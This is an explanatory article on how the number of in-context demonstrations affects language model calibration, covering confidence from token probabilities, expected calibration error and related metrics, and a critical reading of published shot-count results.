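# How the number of in-context demonstrations changes language model calibration

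## In-context learning, confidence and calibration

In-context learning is when a language model performs a task using examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match the share of those answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Adding examples to a prompt usually makes a model's answers more accurate, but published measurements disagree about whether its probabilities stay in line with its accuracy as accuracy rises.

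### Prompts with zero, one and four demonstrations

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3. A demonstration is one input with its answer. The shot count, k, is the number of demonstrations in the prompt before the question. Here is one question about a film review at three shot counts.

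```
k = 0
Review: A slow start, but the ending is lovely.
Sentiment:

k = 1
Review: The jokes fall flat.
Sentiment: Negative
Review: A slow start, but the ending is lovely.
Sentiment:

k = 4
Review: The jokes fall flat.
Sentiment: Negative
Review: I would happily see it again.
Sentiment: Positive
Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment: Negative
Review: The cast is superb.
Sentiment: Positive
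Review: A slow start, but the ending is lovely.
Sentiment:
```

The model reads the whole prompt as text and predicts what comes next. At k = 0, nothing in this prompt indicates that the answer should be one of two words, so "Mixed" would be a sensible continuation. This is why Brown and colleagues included a plain-language instruction in their zero-shot prompts. One demonstration shows the layout and one of the labels. Four show both labels and give some indication of where the boundary between them lies. With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in its 2,048-token window.

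Prompts with the same number of demonstrations can still differ in which demonstrations they use and how they order them. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that reordering four sentiment demonstrations could change a smaller GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%. A result for four demonstrations therefore means little unless it is averaged over many prompts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, for example, drew a new set of demonstrations for each test question and ran every experiment ten times.

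### Reading a confidence from the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After the last "Sentiment:" it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The experimenter needs only the entries for the allowed labels. Suppose "Positive" has probability 0.54 and "Negative" 0.06, while the remaining 0.40 lies on tokens that are not labels at all. Dividing both by their sum, 0.60, gives 0.90 and 0.10. The model's answer is "Positive" and its confidence is 0.90. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, write the general rule for a top-ranked answer ŷ and a set of candidate answers 𝒴 as

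$$
\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\hat{y} \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y' \mid \text{prompt})}
$$

Not all papers normalise confidence over the label words. Zhang and colleagues report a mean zero-shot confidence of 0.214 for LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, on AGNews, a four-topic news classification task. The largest of four probabilities that sum to one is at least 0.25, so their figure must be the raw probability of the token. The choice between raw and normalised confidence matters most at low k. In the example above, the same prediction has a raw confidence of 0.54 and a normalised confidence of 0.90. A demonstration that only made the model keep to the two label words would raise the raw confidence towards 0.90 and leave the normalised confidence unchanged.

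The probability of a label longer than one token takes more work to compute, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, give the example of two labels for bank queries, `card_arrived` and `card_declined`, which begin the same way, so the first token cannot distinguish them. They address this by arranging the labels as a tree of tokens and running the model along its branches.

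The wording of an answer also affects its probability. In one question from Jiang and colleagues, the correct answer "devoted" has probability 0.04 and its paraphrase "dedicated" has 0.94. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by listing lettered options in the prompt and measuring the probability of the letter, which can't be paraphrased.

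Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer, so that it writes, for example, "Positive, 85%". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that this verbalised confidence is not interchangeable with token probability, since either can be well calibrated while the other is poorly calibrated. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested chat models including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude and found that verbalised confidence was typically better calibrated than token probability, often with half the error. In contrast, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports worse calibration for verbalised confidence, which averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token confidence on the same items.

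Part of this conflict comes from how researchers measure confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability after different preceding text. Across five open models and four question-answering datasets, the mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the preceding text also changed whether token confidence or stated confidence had the lower calibration error. Token confidence therefore depends on the context as well as the answer, and demonstrations are part of that context.

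*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces the confidence a model states in writing to activity inside the network at the line break after the answer. At its peak, this activity explained a further 38% of the variance in stated confidence after accounting for token probabilities, so the written number is not just a copy of the token probability. Zhang and colleagues and Dhar and colleagues, who vary the number of demonstrations, both measure token probabilities, and "confidence" without a qualifier means token probability here.

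### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

$$
P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}
$$

where y is the true label. In words, among answers with confidence p, a fraction p are right. Nothing in the condition demands high accuracy. A model that attaches 0.7 to everything and is right 70% of the time meets it exactly.

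A real test set seldom has many answers at precisely the same confidence, so researchers sort the answers into M bins, usually ten of equal width, and compare averages within each. Expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$
\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|
$$

Here n is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of answers in that bin that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is the mean confidence of all answers in the bin. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

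Take a hundred answers. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 45 of these are right. The other forty have confidence 0.6, and 26 are right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |
| All | 100 | 71 | 0.71 | +0.07 | 0.11 |

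Mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. Subtracting the accuracy of 0.71 leaves a signed gap of 0.07, so the model is overconfident on average. In the signed gap, the second group's mild underconfidence offsets some of the first group's overconfidence. The ECE is larger, at 0.11, because it takes absolute values before adding the two groups' gaps. ECE therefore does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and its value also varies somewhat with the choice of bins.

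Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. For labels with probabilities pᵢ, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, so a split of 0.5 and 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 0.9 and 0.1 has about 0.47 bits. Researchers can calculate entropy without knowing the correct answers, so it is useful for tracking whether a model becomes more confident as the number of demonstrations increases. For the same reason, it cannot show whether accuracy justifies that confidence.

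AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It measures only ranking, so halving every confidence would badly miscalibrate the model in the table but leave its AUROC unchanged. The model's AUROC is about 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, so its confidence does little to identify its mistakes.

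The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and the hundred answers score 0.218. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also penalizes uninformative confidence. Attaching 0.71 to all hundred answers would bring the ECE to zero, and so would attaching 0.75 to the first group and 0.65 to the second. The Brier score is slightly better in the second case, 0.2035 against 0.2059, because the confidences distinguish the more accurate group from the less accurate one.

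### Base and instruction-tuned models

A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is then trained on instructions with good responses, and often on human judgements of which response is better (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Studies of shot count use both kinds, and their calibration differs even with no demonstrations in the prompt.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The prompts contained only the question and its options, with no demonstrations. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. Putting the question in the tuned model's chat format raised ECE by another 0.027. For the 8-billion-parameter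 Llama 3.1 model, the two steps together raised accuracy from 62.8% to 69.1% and ECE from 0.066 to 0.167. These ECE figures cover the probabilities of all four options, not just the top one, so they aren't directly comparable with figures computed the usual way, but the error rose in every pair.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports a similar result when calibration is measured over the meanings of answers instead of their exact tokens. Nearly all the base models tested, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered without written-out reasoning, but tuning could disrupt this. Calibration therefore doesn't always track accuracy, even without demonstrations, and a tuned model's curve of ECE against k may start high for reasons unrelated to k.

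### Two meanings of "calibration"

A search for work on calibration and in-context learning mostly turns up papers on topics other than statistical calibration, which is the matching of confidence to accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues wrote of calibrating GPT-3 before use, they meant removing label bias, a preference for some labels that comes from the prompt or from training rather than from the question. Their method estimates this bias from the model's output on an empty input such as "N/A" and cancels it to raise accuracy. A footnote in their paper distinguishes this goal from statistical calibration.

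Later papers kept using "calibration" in this sense. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) calls its refinement "domain-context calibration". *TricalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, still applies two methods of this family under the name "calibration", but notes that its own measure of lopsided predictions is not a measure of probabilistic calibration. Zhang and colleagues and Dhar and colleagues both make the same distinction in their reviews of earlier work.

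Removing label bias and improving calibration are different aims. A model could label half of a balanced set of reviews "Positive" and half "Negative", always with confidence 0.99, and be right 70% of the time under each label. It would have no label bias, but its signed gap would be 0.29. Removing a label bias may also improve the ECE, but a gain in accuracy alone does not show that it did.

### Accuracy rises with k; confidence may not match it

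More demonstrations usually improve accuracy. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 64.3% on TriviaQA with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. However, Zhao and colleagues found that mean accuracy on DBPedia, a task with 14 topics, fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one.

A gain in accuracy can leave calibration better or worse. If, in the example of the hundred answers, extra demonstrations corrected seven mistakes in the 0.6 group without changing any confidence, 33 of that group's 40 answers would be right. Accuracy would rise from 0.71 to 0.78, which equals mean confidence, so the signed gap would vanish. But the ECE would rise from 0.11 to 0.18, because the corrected answers were in a group whose confidence was already too low. The question is therefore whether, as k and accuracy increase, confidence rises by the same amount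 as accuracy and whether it rises on the answers that are right.

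## What expected calibration error measures and what it hides

In the earlier table of a hundred answers, the model was overconfident on one group and mildly underconfident on the other, and ECE added the two errors together. Determining whether demonstrations make a model overconfident or underconfident requires looking at the two errors separately.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence within ECE

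Let O be the part of ECE that comes from bins where mean confidence exceeds accuracy, and U the part that comes from bins where accuracy exceeds mean confidence:

$$
O = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \max\bigl(0,\ \text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr), \qquad
U = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \max\bigl(0,\ \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)
$$

Then ECE = O + U and the signed gap = O − U. For the hundred answers, O is 0.09 and U is 0.02, so ECE is 0.11 and the gap is 0.07. Readers can recover both parts from any paper that reports mean confidence, accuracy and ECE, because O is half the sum of ECE and the gap, and U is half their difference.

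Many papers print only accuracy and ECE. Accuracy alone still limits O. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so in an overconfident bin the excess is at most 1 − acc(Bₘ), which is the share of wrong answers in that bin. Summed over the overconfident bins and weighted by their size, the excess is at most the share of wrong answers in the whole test. Therefore

$$
O \le 1 - \text{accuracy}, \qquad U = \text{ECE} - O \ \ge\ \text{ECE} - (1 - \text{accuracy})
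$$

Here is the bound at work on invented results for one model.

| Shot count | Accuracy | ECE | Largest possible O | Smallest possible U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A plot of ECE against k would be a flat line. At k = 0, the error could be all overconfidence or all underconfidence. At k = 8, at least three quarters of it is underconfidence. The model is right 95% of the time, but its mean confidence is at most 0.85, so the signed gap is −0.10 or lower.

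The bound holds when accuracy and ECE are computed on the same answers and ECE uses only the probability of the top-ranked answer, not the probabilities of all the options. Because it holds for each prompt separately, it also holds for averages over prompts, so it applies to most published tables of accuracy and ECE by shot count.

As demonstrations raise accuracy, the maximum possible overconfidence falls, regardless of how the model's confidence changes. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 1.0 has an ECE of 1 − accuracy. If demonstrations raise its accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9, its ECE falls from 0.4 to 0.1 even though its confidence stays at 1.0.

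Si, Min and colleagues (2022) produced this effect with real predictions in *Re-Examining Calibration*. They resampled the answers of an overconfident question-answering system so that 10%, 50% or 90% were right, and ECE was 0.700, 0.342 and 0.080 respectively. The system itself stayed the same. A fall in ECE as k increases is therefore weak evidence that demonstrations improved a model's confidence estimates, unless ECE falls by more than the gain in accuracy alone would produce.

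The effect is strong only when a model is already very overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues plotted ECE against accuracy for the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, and found no noticeable correlation. Their models were mostly well calibrated on these tasks, so O was seldom near its ceiling.

### Low error at chance accuracy

Suppose a model performs at chance on a two-label task. It gives its preferred label a probability of 0.52 each time and is right half the time. Its ECE is 0.02, which is excellent by the standards of most papers, but its answers are no more accurate than a coin toss. With eight demonstrations, suppose the model learns the task and is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.88. Its ECE is now 0.08, four times worse than at k = 0, even though the eight-shot model is clearly more useful.

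The Brier score, where lower is better, sensibly ranks eight demonstrations (0.166) ahead of none (0.250). But it doesn't measure only calibration either. If a perfectly calibrated model has the same confidence p on every answer, its accuracy is also p and its Brier score is p(1 − p). That score falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.09 at p = 0.9, so a Brier curve can improve just because accuracy rises.

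Zero-shot ECE can also mislead in the opposite direction. A model that answers "Positive" to every review with confidence 0.95 is right half the time on a balanced test set, so its ECE is 0.45. Almost any useful demonstration will lower that. Whether ECE appears to rise or fall from k = 0 to k = 1 can therefore depend on whether a model that cannot yet do the task spreads its probability across the labels or puts most of it on one. A zero-shot ECE is informative only alongside the model's accuracy, the accuracy of guessing, and the signed gap between confidence and accuracy.

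ECE has the same weakness at higher accuracy. Si and colleagues tested a baseline that gave every test answer the same confidence, equal to the accuracy on a separate development set. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, its ECE was 0.020, lower than that of any proper calibration method they tested, even though it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### MacroCE, which weighs right and wrong answers equally

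Si and colleagues proposed another measure, the macro-average calibration error or MacroCE. It takes the average shortfall from 1 among right answers and the average confidence among wrong answers, then the mean of the two. With c̄ᵣ for mean confidence on right answers and c̄w for mean confidence on wrong ones,

$$
\text{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - \bar{c}_r) + \bar{c}_w\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1 - (\bar{c}_r - \bar{c}_w)\bigr]
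$$

A model that assigns the same confidence to every answer always has a MacroCE of 0.50. If that confidence is 0.9 and demonstrations raise accuracy from 0.60 to 0.85, ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.05 while MacroCE stays at 0.50.

ECE can fall while MacroCE rises. In the hundred answers, mean confidence is 0.790 on the right ones and 0.755 on the wrong ones, so MacroCE is 0.48. Setting each group's confidence to its true accuracy brings ECE to zero, but it also moves the two means closer together, to 0.713 and 0.702, which raises MacroCE to 0.49.

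In the resampling experiment, MacroCE was 0.443, 0.445 and 0.453 at the three accuracies. Si and colleagues present this as robustness, but it follows almost directly from the design, because resampling right and wrong answers barely changes the mean confidence of each group. Their small study with people is better evidence that MacroCE measures something ECE doesn't. Five annotators for each way of showing confidence judged whether a system's answers to 100 questions were right. Temperature scaling had the better ECE, 0.047 against 0.331 for a rival method that gave only confidences of 0 or 1. But the rival had the better MacroCE, 0.317 against 0.425, and annotators using it had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.58 against 0.54.

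However, MacroCE is not a better version of ECE, because it cannot detect general overconfidence. Its formula depends only on the difference between the two means, so subtracting 0.2 from every confidence leaves the score unchanged, as long as none falls below zero. MacroCE also penalises intermediate confidences, even when they match the chance of being right. A model gets the lowest expected score by putting confidence 1 on every answer that is likelier to be right than its overall accuracy, and 0 on the rest. For a model that is right 90% of the time, an answer with an 85% chance of being right would get a confidence of 0. Si and colleagues acknowledge that some uses call for intermediate confidences, which their measure discourages.

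If ECE falls with k and MacroCE stays flat, average confidence has moved closer to accuracy, but confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports both measures by number of demonstrations. Some of the paper's other MacroCE figures are above 100, which should be the maximum, and one is 106.3, so the calculation must differ from the definition in some way.

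### Raw probabilities, bins and smoothing

Whether ECE rises or falls as demonstrations are added can depend on whether it is computed from raw or normalised probabilities. For example, a model might have 70% accuracy and a normalised confidence of 0.80 at both k = 0 and k = 4, so its normalised ECE stays at 0.10. If the label words receive half of the model's probability at k = 0 and all of it at k = 4, raw confidence rises from 0.40 to 0.80 and raw ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10. If they instead receive 90% of the probability at k = 0, raw confidence rises from 0.72 to 0.80 and raw ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.10.

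Bins can have equal width, each covering the same range of confidence, or equal size, each holding the same number of answers. Kadavath and colleagues used ten of equal size. The difference matters when demonstrations make a model so confident that nearly all its answers fall into the top equal-width bin, from 0.9 to 1.0. For example, a model might give 50 answers at 0.91 confidence, all correct, and 50 at 0.99, of which 45 are correct. The top equal-width bin holds all 100 answers, and its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so ECE is zero. Two equal-size bins separate the groups and give an ECE of 0.09.

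Si and colleagues computed ECE both ways in 16 settings and never found a difference above 0.005. The split into O and U explains why. If a model is overconfident in every bin, U is zero and ECE equals the signed gap, wherever the bins are drawn. Most of their settings were close to this. The choice of bins starts to matter when O and U are both present and the signed gap is small, meaning that the model is near calibration on average. *Calibrate* (2022) gives an example from outside language models, a classifier of breast cancer data whose plot of accuracy against confidence changes a great deal between eight bins and ten.

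Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Smooth ECE*, that a tiny change in confidence can cause a huge change in ECE. If a model is right 60% of the time and assigns every answer a confidence of 0.600, its ECE is zero. If its confidence then rises to 0.601 on the right answers and falls to 0.599 on the wrong ones, a bin boundary at 0.6 separates the two groups and ECE jumps to 0.48.

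Their replacement has no bins. Write fᵢ for the confidence in answer i and yᵢ for its outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. At each point t between 0 and 1, one averages the differences yᵢ − fᵢ, giving more weight to answers whose confidence is close to t, and then adds up the absolute values over all t:

$$
\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Bigl|\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, f_i)\,(y_i - f_i) \Bigr| \, dt
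$$

K is a bell curve of width σ, folded back at 0 and 1 so that all its weight stays between them. A wider curve mixes more answers together and can only lower the result. Błasiok and Nakkiran use this to set the width automatically, by choosing the σ at which smECE equals σ. The larger a model's calibration error, the more smoothing it gets.

Dhar and colleagues use smooth ECE for their shot curves. The total weight of each bell curve is one, so O, U and the bound O ≤ 1 − accuracy still apply. Smooth ECE values are not interchangeable with binned ones. On one dataset plotted by Błasiok and Nakkiran, 15-bin ECE was 0.161 and smooth ECE was 0.138. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that a different measure, also called "smooth ECE", smooths the outcomes instead of the differences, with a fixed width of 0.01.

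### The number of test items

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test, because the accuracy in each bin differs from its true value by chance and ECE counts every deviation as error. For a bin of s answers, each with probability p of being right, the average deviation is about

$$
0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{s}}
$$

Even a perfectly calibrated model that is right 80% of the time in every bin would have a measured calibration error of about 0.06, on average, with 300 test items in ten equal-size bins. With 3,000 items, the average would be about 0.02. Differences of a few hundredths between neighbouring shot counts on a small test may therefore be only noise.

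The noise in ECE also shrinks as accuracy rises. For 300 items it is about 0.07 when p is 0.5 and 0.03 when p is 0.95, so even if a model were perfectly calibrated at every k, its measured ECE would fall as demonstrations raised its accuracy. MacroCE gets noisier as accuracy rises, because it gives wrong answers half the weight, and at 95% accuracy only 15 of the 300 answers are wrong.

### Averaging over prompts and pooling answers

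Researchers who sample many prompts can compute ECE for each prompt and average the results, or pool all the answers and compute ECE once. Suppose two prompts both give answers at a confidence of 0.8, but one yields 70% accuracy and the other 90%. Averaging gives an ECE of 0.10 and pooling gives zero. With the same bins, pooling never gives a higher ECE than averaging. The pooled figure describes the collection of prompts, but someone who uses a single prompt will get that prompt's error. The drawback of averaging is that each ECE is computed from fewer answers, and the noise described above does not average away.

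Dhar and colleagues build a new prompt for every test question, compute expected calibration error over 300 questions, and average the results of ten such runs on most datasets. Because each run pools hundreds of prompts, overconfidence on some prompts can offset underconfidence on others.

Calibration errors in different subjects can cancel in the same way. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, measured LLaMA-65B on the 57 subjects of MMLU and found that ECE was lower for all subjects combined than for most subjects individually. In a smaller example with five subjects, the combined ECE was 0.02, and the ECE for virology, the worst of the five, was 250% higher.

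Some of this is probably noise from small samples. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.10 on a subject with 100 questions. Li and colleagues concede that the small MMLU samples make individual curves jagged, but say the pattern also holds on XNLI, a multilingual inference test with larger samples. I see reason to doubt the size of the cancellation on MMLU, but not that it occurs.

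Adding demonstrations can raise pooled ECE even when it reduces the average calibration error per subject. Suppose a model is overconfident by 0.10 in mathematics and underconfident by 0.10 in history, with the same confidence and number of questions in each. Its pooled ECE is zero. If demonstrations reduce the error in mathematics to 0.04 and leave history unchanged, the average error per subject falls from 0.10 to 0.07, but pooled ECE rises from zero to 0.03. Someone reading a paper that reported only the pooled figure would conclude that demonstrations had harmed calibration.

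### What a shot-count experiment should hold fixed

If the number of demonstrations is to explain a change in calibration, nothing else that affects accuracy or confidence should change with it.

- Test items. Every shot count needs the same questions, and the demonstrations should come from a separate pool. Kadavath and colleagues drew theirs at random from the test sets themselves, and for MMLU they drew across all subjects, so a law question might follow examples from chemistry.
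- Answer format. Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration when the prompt listed lettered options than with BIG-Bench's default format, and worse calibration when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. The instruction and the list of allowed answers should therefore be present at k = 0 as well, or the first demonstration will teach the format along with the task.
- Label balance. The test set should keep its mix of labels, and so should the demonstrations as far as k allows. One demonstration can show only one label, so at k = 1 the experimenter has to rotate the label across prompts.
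- Demonstration selection. For Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, Dhar and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.257 with randomly chosen demonstrations and 0.183 with demonstrations similar to the question. On one task, choosing between tools, the figures were 0.230 and 0.094; on another, spotting counterfactual statements in product reviews, similarity made the error slightly worse. The selection rule should stay the same at every k, and ideally each longer prompt would contain the shorter one.
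- Reasoning text. Demonstrations with written-out reasoning lead a model to write its own before it answers. Token confidence depends on the text before the answer, as Kim and Kang found, so a comparison between a bare zero-shot prompt and four worked solutions changes two things at once. Either every shot count includes reasoning or none does.

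## Accuracy and calibration from zero to eight demonstrations

The claim that demonstrations improve accuracy but worsen calibration comes largely from Zhang and colleagues. They tested LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta released in 2023, with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 demonstrations, and computed ECE with ten bins. Their tasks included classifying short texts and answering multiple-choice reasoning questions. In the final version of the paper, published at the NAACL conference in 2024, they conclude that calibration gets worse with the first few demonstrations and then improves. According to the caption of their main figure, the worsening occurs below three demonstrations, while accuracy improves as demonstrations are added.

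That summary fits only some of the tasks. With LLaMA-30B, ECE rose and then fell on SST-2, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it rose and stayed up. On AGNews, the four-topic news task, it instead fell from 0.261 to 0.043 as soon as the prompt contained demonstrations.

### Underconfidence on film reviews

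With one demonstration, LLaMA-30B had an accuracy of 0.930 on SST-2 and an ECE of 0.163. Zhang and colleagues do not split the ECE into overconfidence and underconfidence, but only 7% of the answers were wrong, so by the bound from the previous section, overconfidence can account for at most 0.070 of it. At least 0.093, more than half, is underconfidence. Mean confidence must have been between 0.767 and 0.907, below the accuracy.

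Underconfidence can make ECE rise and then fall even if confidence increases with every demonstration, as in these invented figures for a model that is never overconfident in any bin:

| Shot count | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The first demonstration raises accuracy by 28 percentage points and confidence by 17. By the eighth, confidence has nearly caught up with accuracy. The model becomes more accurate without losing anything, so "trade-off" is a misleading term for this curve.

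Some of the underconfidence may also come from using raw probabilities. The zero-shot confidence that Zhang and colleagues report for AGNews has to be a raw token probability, as explained earlier, and they may have measured SST-2 the same way. If the two labels together received 0.85 of the probability, for example, a raw confidence of 0.80 would become 0.94 when normalised, close to the accuracy of 0.93. The raw confidence would then be low mainly because some probability went to words other than the labels, not because the model was uncertain about the review's sentiment.

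### The immediate fall on AGNews

The same issue is clearer in AGNews, which has four labels. Mean zero-shot confidence was 0.214, and the top-ranked label has at least a quarter of the labels' combined probability. The four labels therefore received at most 0.856 of the total probability on average, and at least 0.144 went to other tokens.

If the confidence of 0.214 and the ECE of 0.261 come from the same runs, LLaMA-30B's zero-shot accuracy on news classification was poor, at most 0.475, because mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. If the model did at least as well as guessing, which would give 0.25, its accuracy was higher than its raw confidence, and at least 0.149 of the ECE was underconfidence.

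A demonstration could therefore have raised raw confidence just by moving probability onto the label words. The fall to 0.043 is a real improvement for anyone who uses raw probabilities, but it isn't good evidence that demonstrations improved the model's estimate of its own accuracy. Normalised ECE at zero and one demonstration would help to separate the two effects.

An ECE of 0.043 is also about as low as this kind of test can measure. The example commands in Zhang and colleagues' released code use 300 test items, and with so few items, noise alone can produce an ECE of this size. Any further improvement on AGNews at higher shot counts would be hard to detect.

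### Overconfidence on reasoning tasks

Zhang and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence in each bin and found overconfidence on the reasoning tasks. The rise in ECE therefore reflects confidence that is too low on film reviews and too high on reasoning questions.

The difference matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers a person should check. People will waste time checking correct answers if a film-review classifier is underconfident, and will miss wrong answers if a model is overconfident on science questions. Raising all confidence scores would help in the first case and make the second worse.

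The demonstrations for these tasks also contained written explanations, so the shot count and the reasoning text changed together. Written reasoning could produce overconfidence without any help from the shot count. Write q for the question, r for an explanation and a for an answer. The model's overall probability for an answer is an average over all the explanations it might write:

$$
P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)
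$$

Reading the answer's probability after one explanation gives only P(a | q, r), which leaves out the uncertainty about which explanation the model will write. Suppose the model's explanations lead to the right option 60% of the time and to one particular wrong option 40% of the time. After either kind, the model gives 0.98 to the option it argued for and 0.02 to the other. Its accuracy is about 60% and its measured confidence is 0.98, so it looks badly overconfident. But averaged over explanations, its probability for the right option is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.596, which closely matches its accuracy.

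This example doesn't establish that LLaMA's overconfidence arose this way, but it shows why the rise on CommonsenseQA can't be attributed to the number of demonstrations alone. Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that asking for written reasoning can itself lead to miscalibration, which is a further reason to separate its effect from that of the number of demonstrations.

### Different results in the preprint and the final paper

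The rise and fall in ECE appeared only in later versions of Zhang and colleagues' work. In the abstract of a 2023 workshop version, they wrote that the trade-off between performance and calibration may get worse with more demonstrations. In their December 2023 preprint, ECE rose throughout. By March 2024, they had written in the description accompanying their code that calibration worsened and then improved, as they also report in the NAACL paper.

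The preprint's results for SST-2 are also much more extreme. One accuracy of 0.958 appears with an ECE of 0.458. Here is the same bound applied to both versions:

| SST-2 result | Accuracy | ECE | Largest possible overconfidence | Smallest possible underconfidence | Possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 preprint | 0.958 | 0.458 | 0.042 | 0.416 | 0.500 to 0.584 |
| Final paper, one demonstration | 0.930 | 0.163 | 0.070 | 0.093 | 0.767 to 0.907 |

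At least nine tenths of the calibration error in the preprint result is underconfidence. If the reported figures are correct, the model was right on about 96% of reviews, but its mean confidence was below 0.6. The ECE of 0.458 is exactly what a model with that accuracy would have if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.500. This may be a coincidence, but it makes the figure weak evidence that demonstrations make models overconfident.

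Neither the final abstract nor the description of the code gives a reason for the change. According to the description, the training sets changed when the code was reorganised, and results may "differ slightly". But the same warning appears in *few shot learning*, an earlier codebase, so it doesn't explain why these particular results changed. The example commands don't show which settings produced the published figures. They specify five repeats, where the paper reports ten, and a 30-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, a size that Meta did not release.

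The final paper also gives different ECE values in its main table and in an appendix table that reports the spread across repeated runs. The values differ at zero, one, four and eight demonstrations for both SST-2 and CB, a small test in which the model judges whether one statement follows from another. Some of the appendix values for CB match the December preprint. The main table is the natural one to cite because it supports the paper's stated conclusion, but exactly how far ECE rises on these two tasks is uncertain.

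CB would be weak evidence even without this problem. Its zero-shot accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 56 items, which is fewer than six per bin if ten bins are equally full. With so few items per bin, a perfectly calibrated model that was right 80% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.13, even averaged over ten repeats.

### Model size and instruction tuning

The claim that the trade-off may worsen as models get larger appears in the workshop abstract but not in the later NAACL abstract. The final paper's appendix compares sizes of LLaMA, but at 30 billion parameters it lists the same ECE values at every shot count for CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Such a match is very unlikely, so one row is probably a copying error. Any size comparison that uses either row needs checking against the original outputs.

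Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can lead to miscalibration, which agrees with the zero-shot comparisons of base and tuned models described earlier. In their SST-2 results, however, the fine-tuned versions of LLaMA have lower ECE than their base models once the prompt includes demonstrations.

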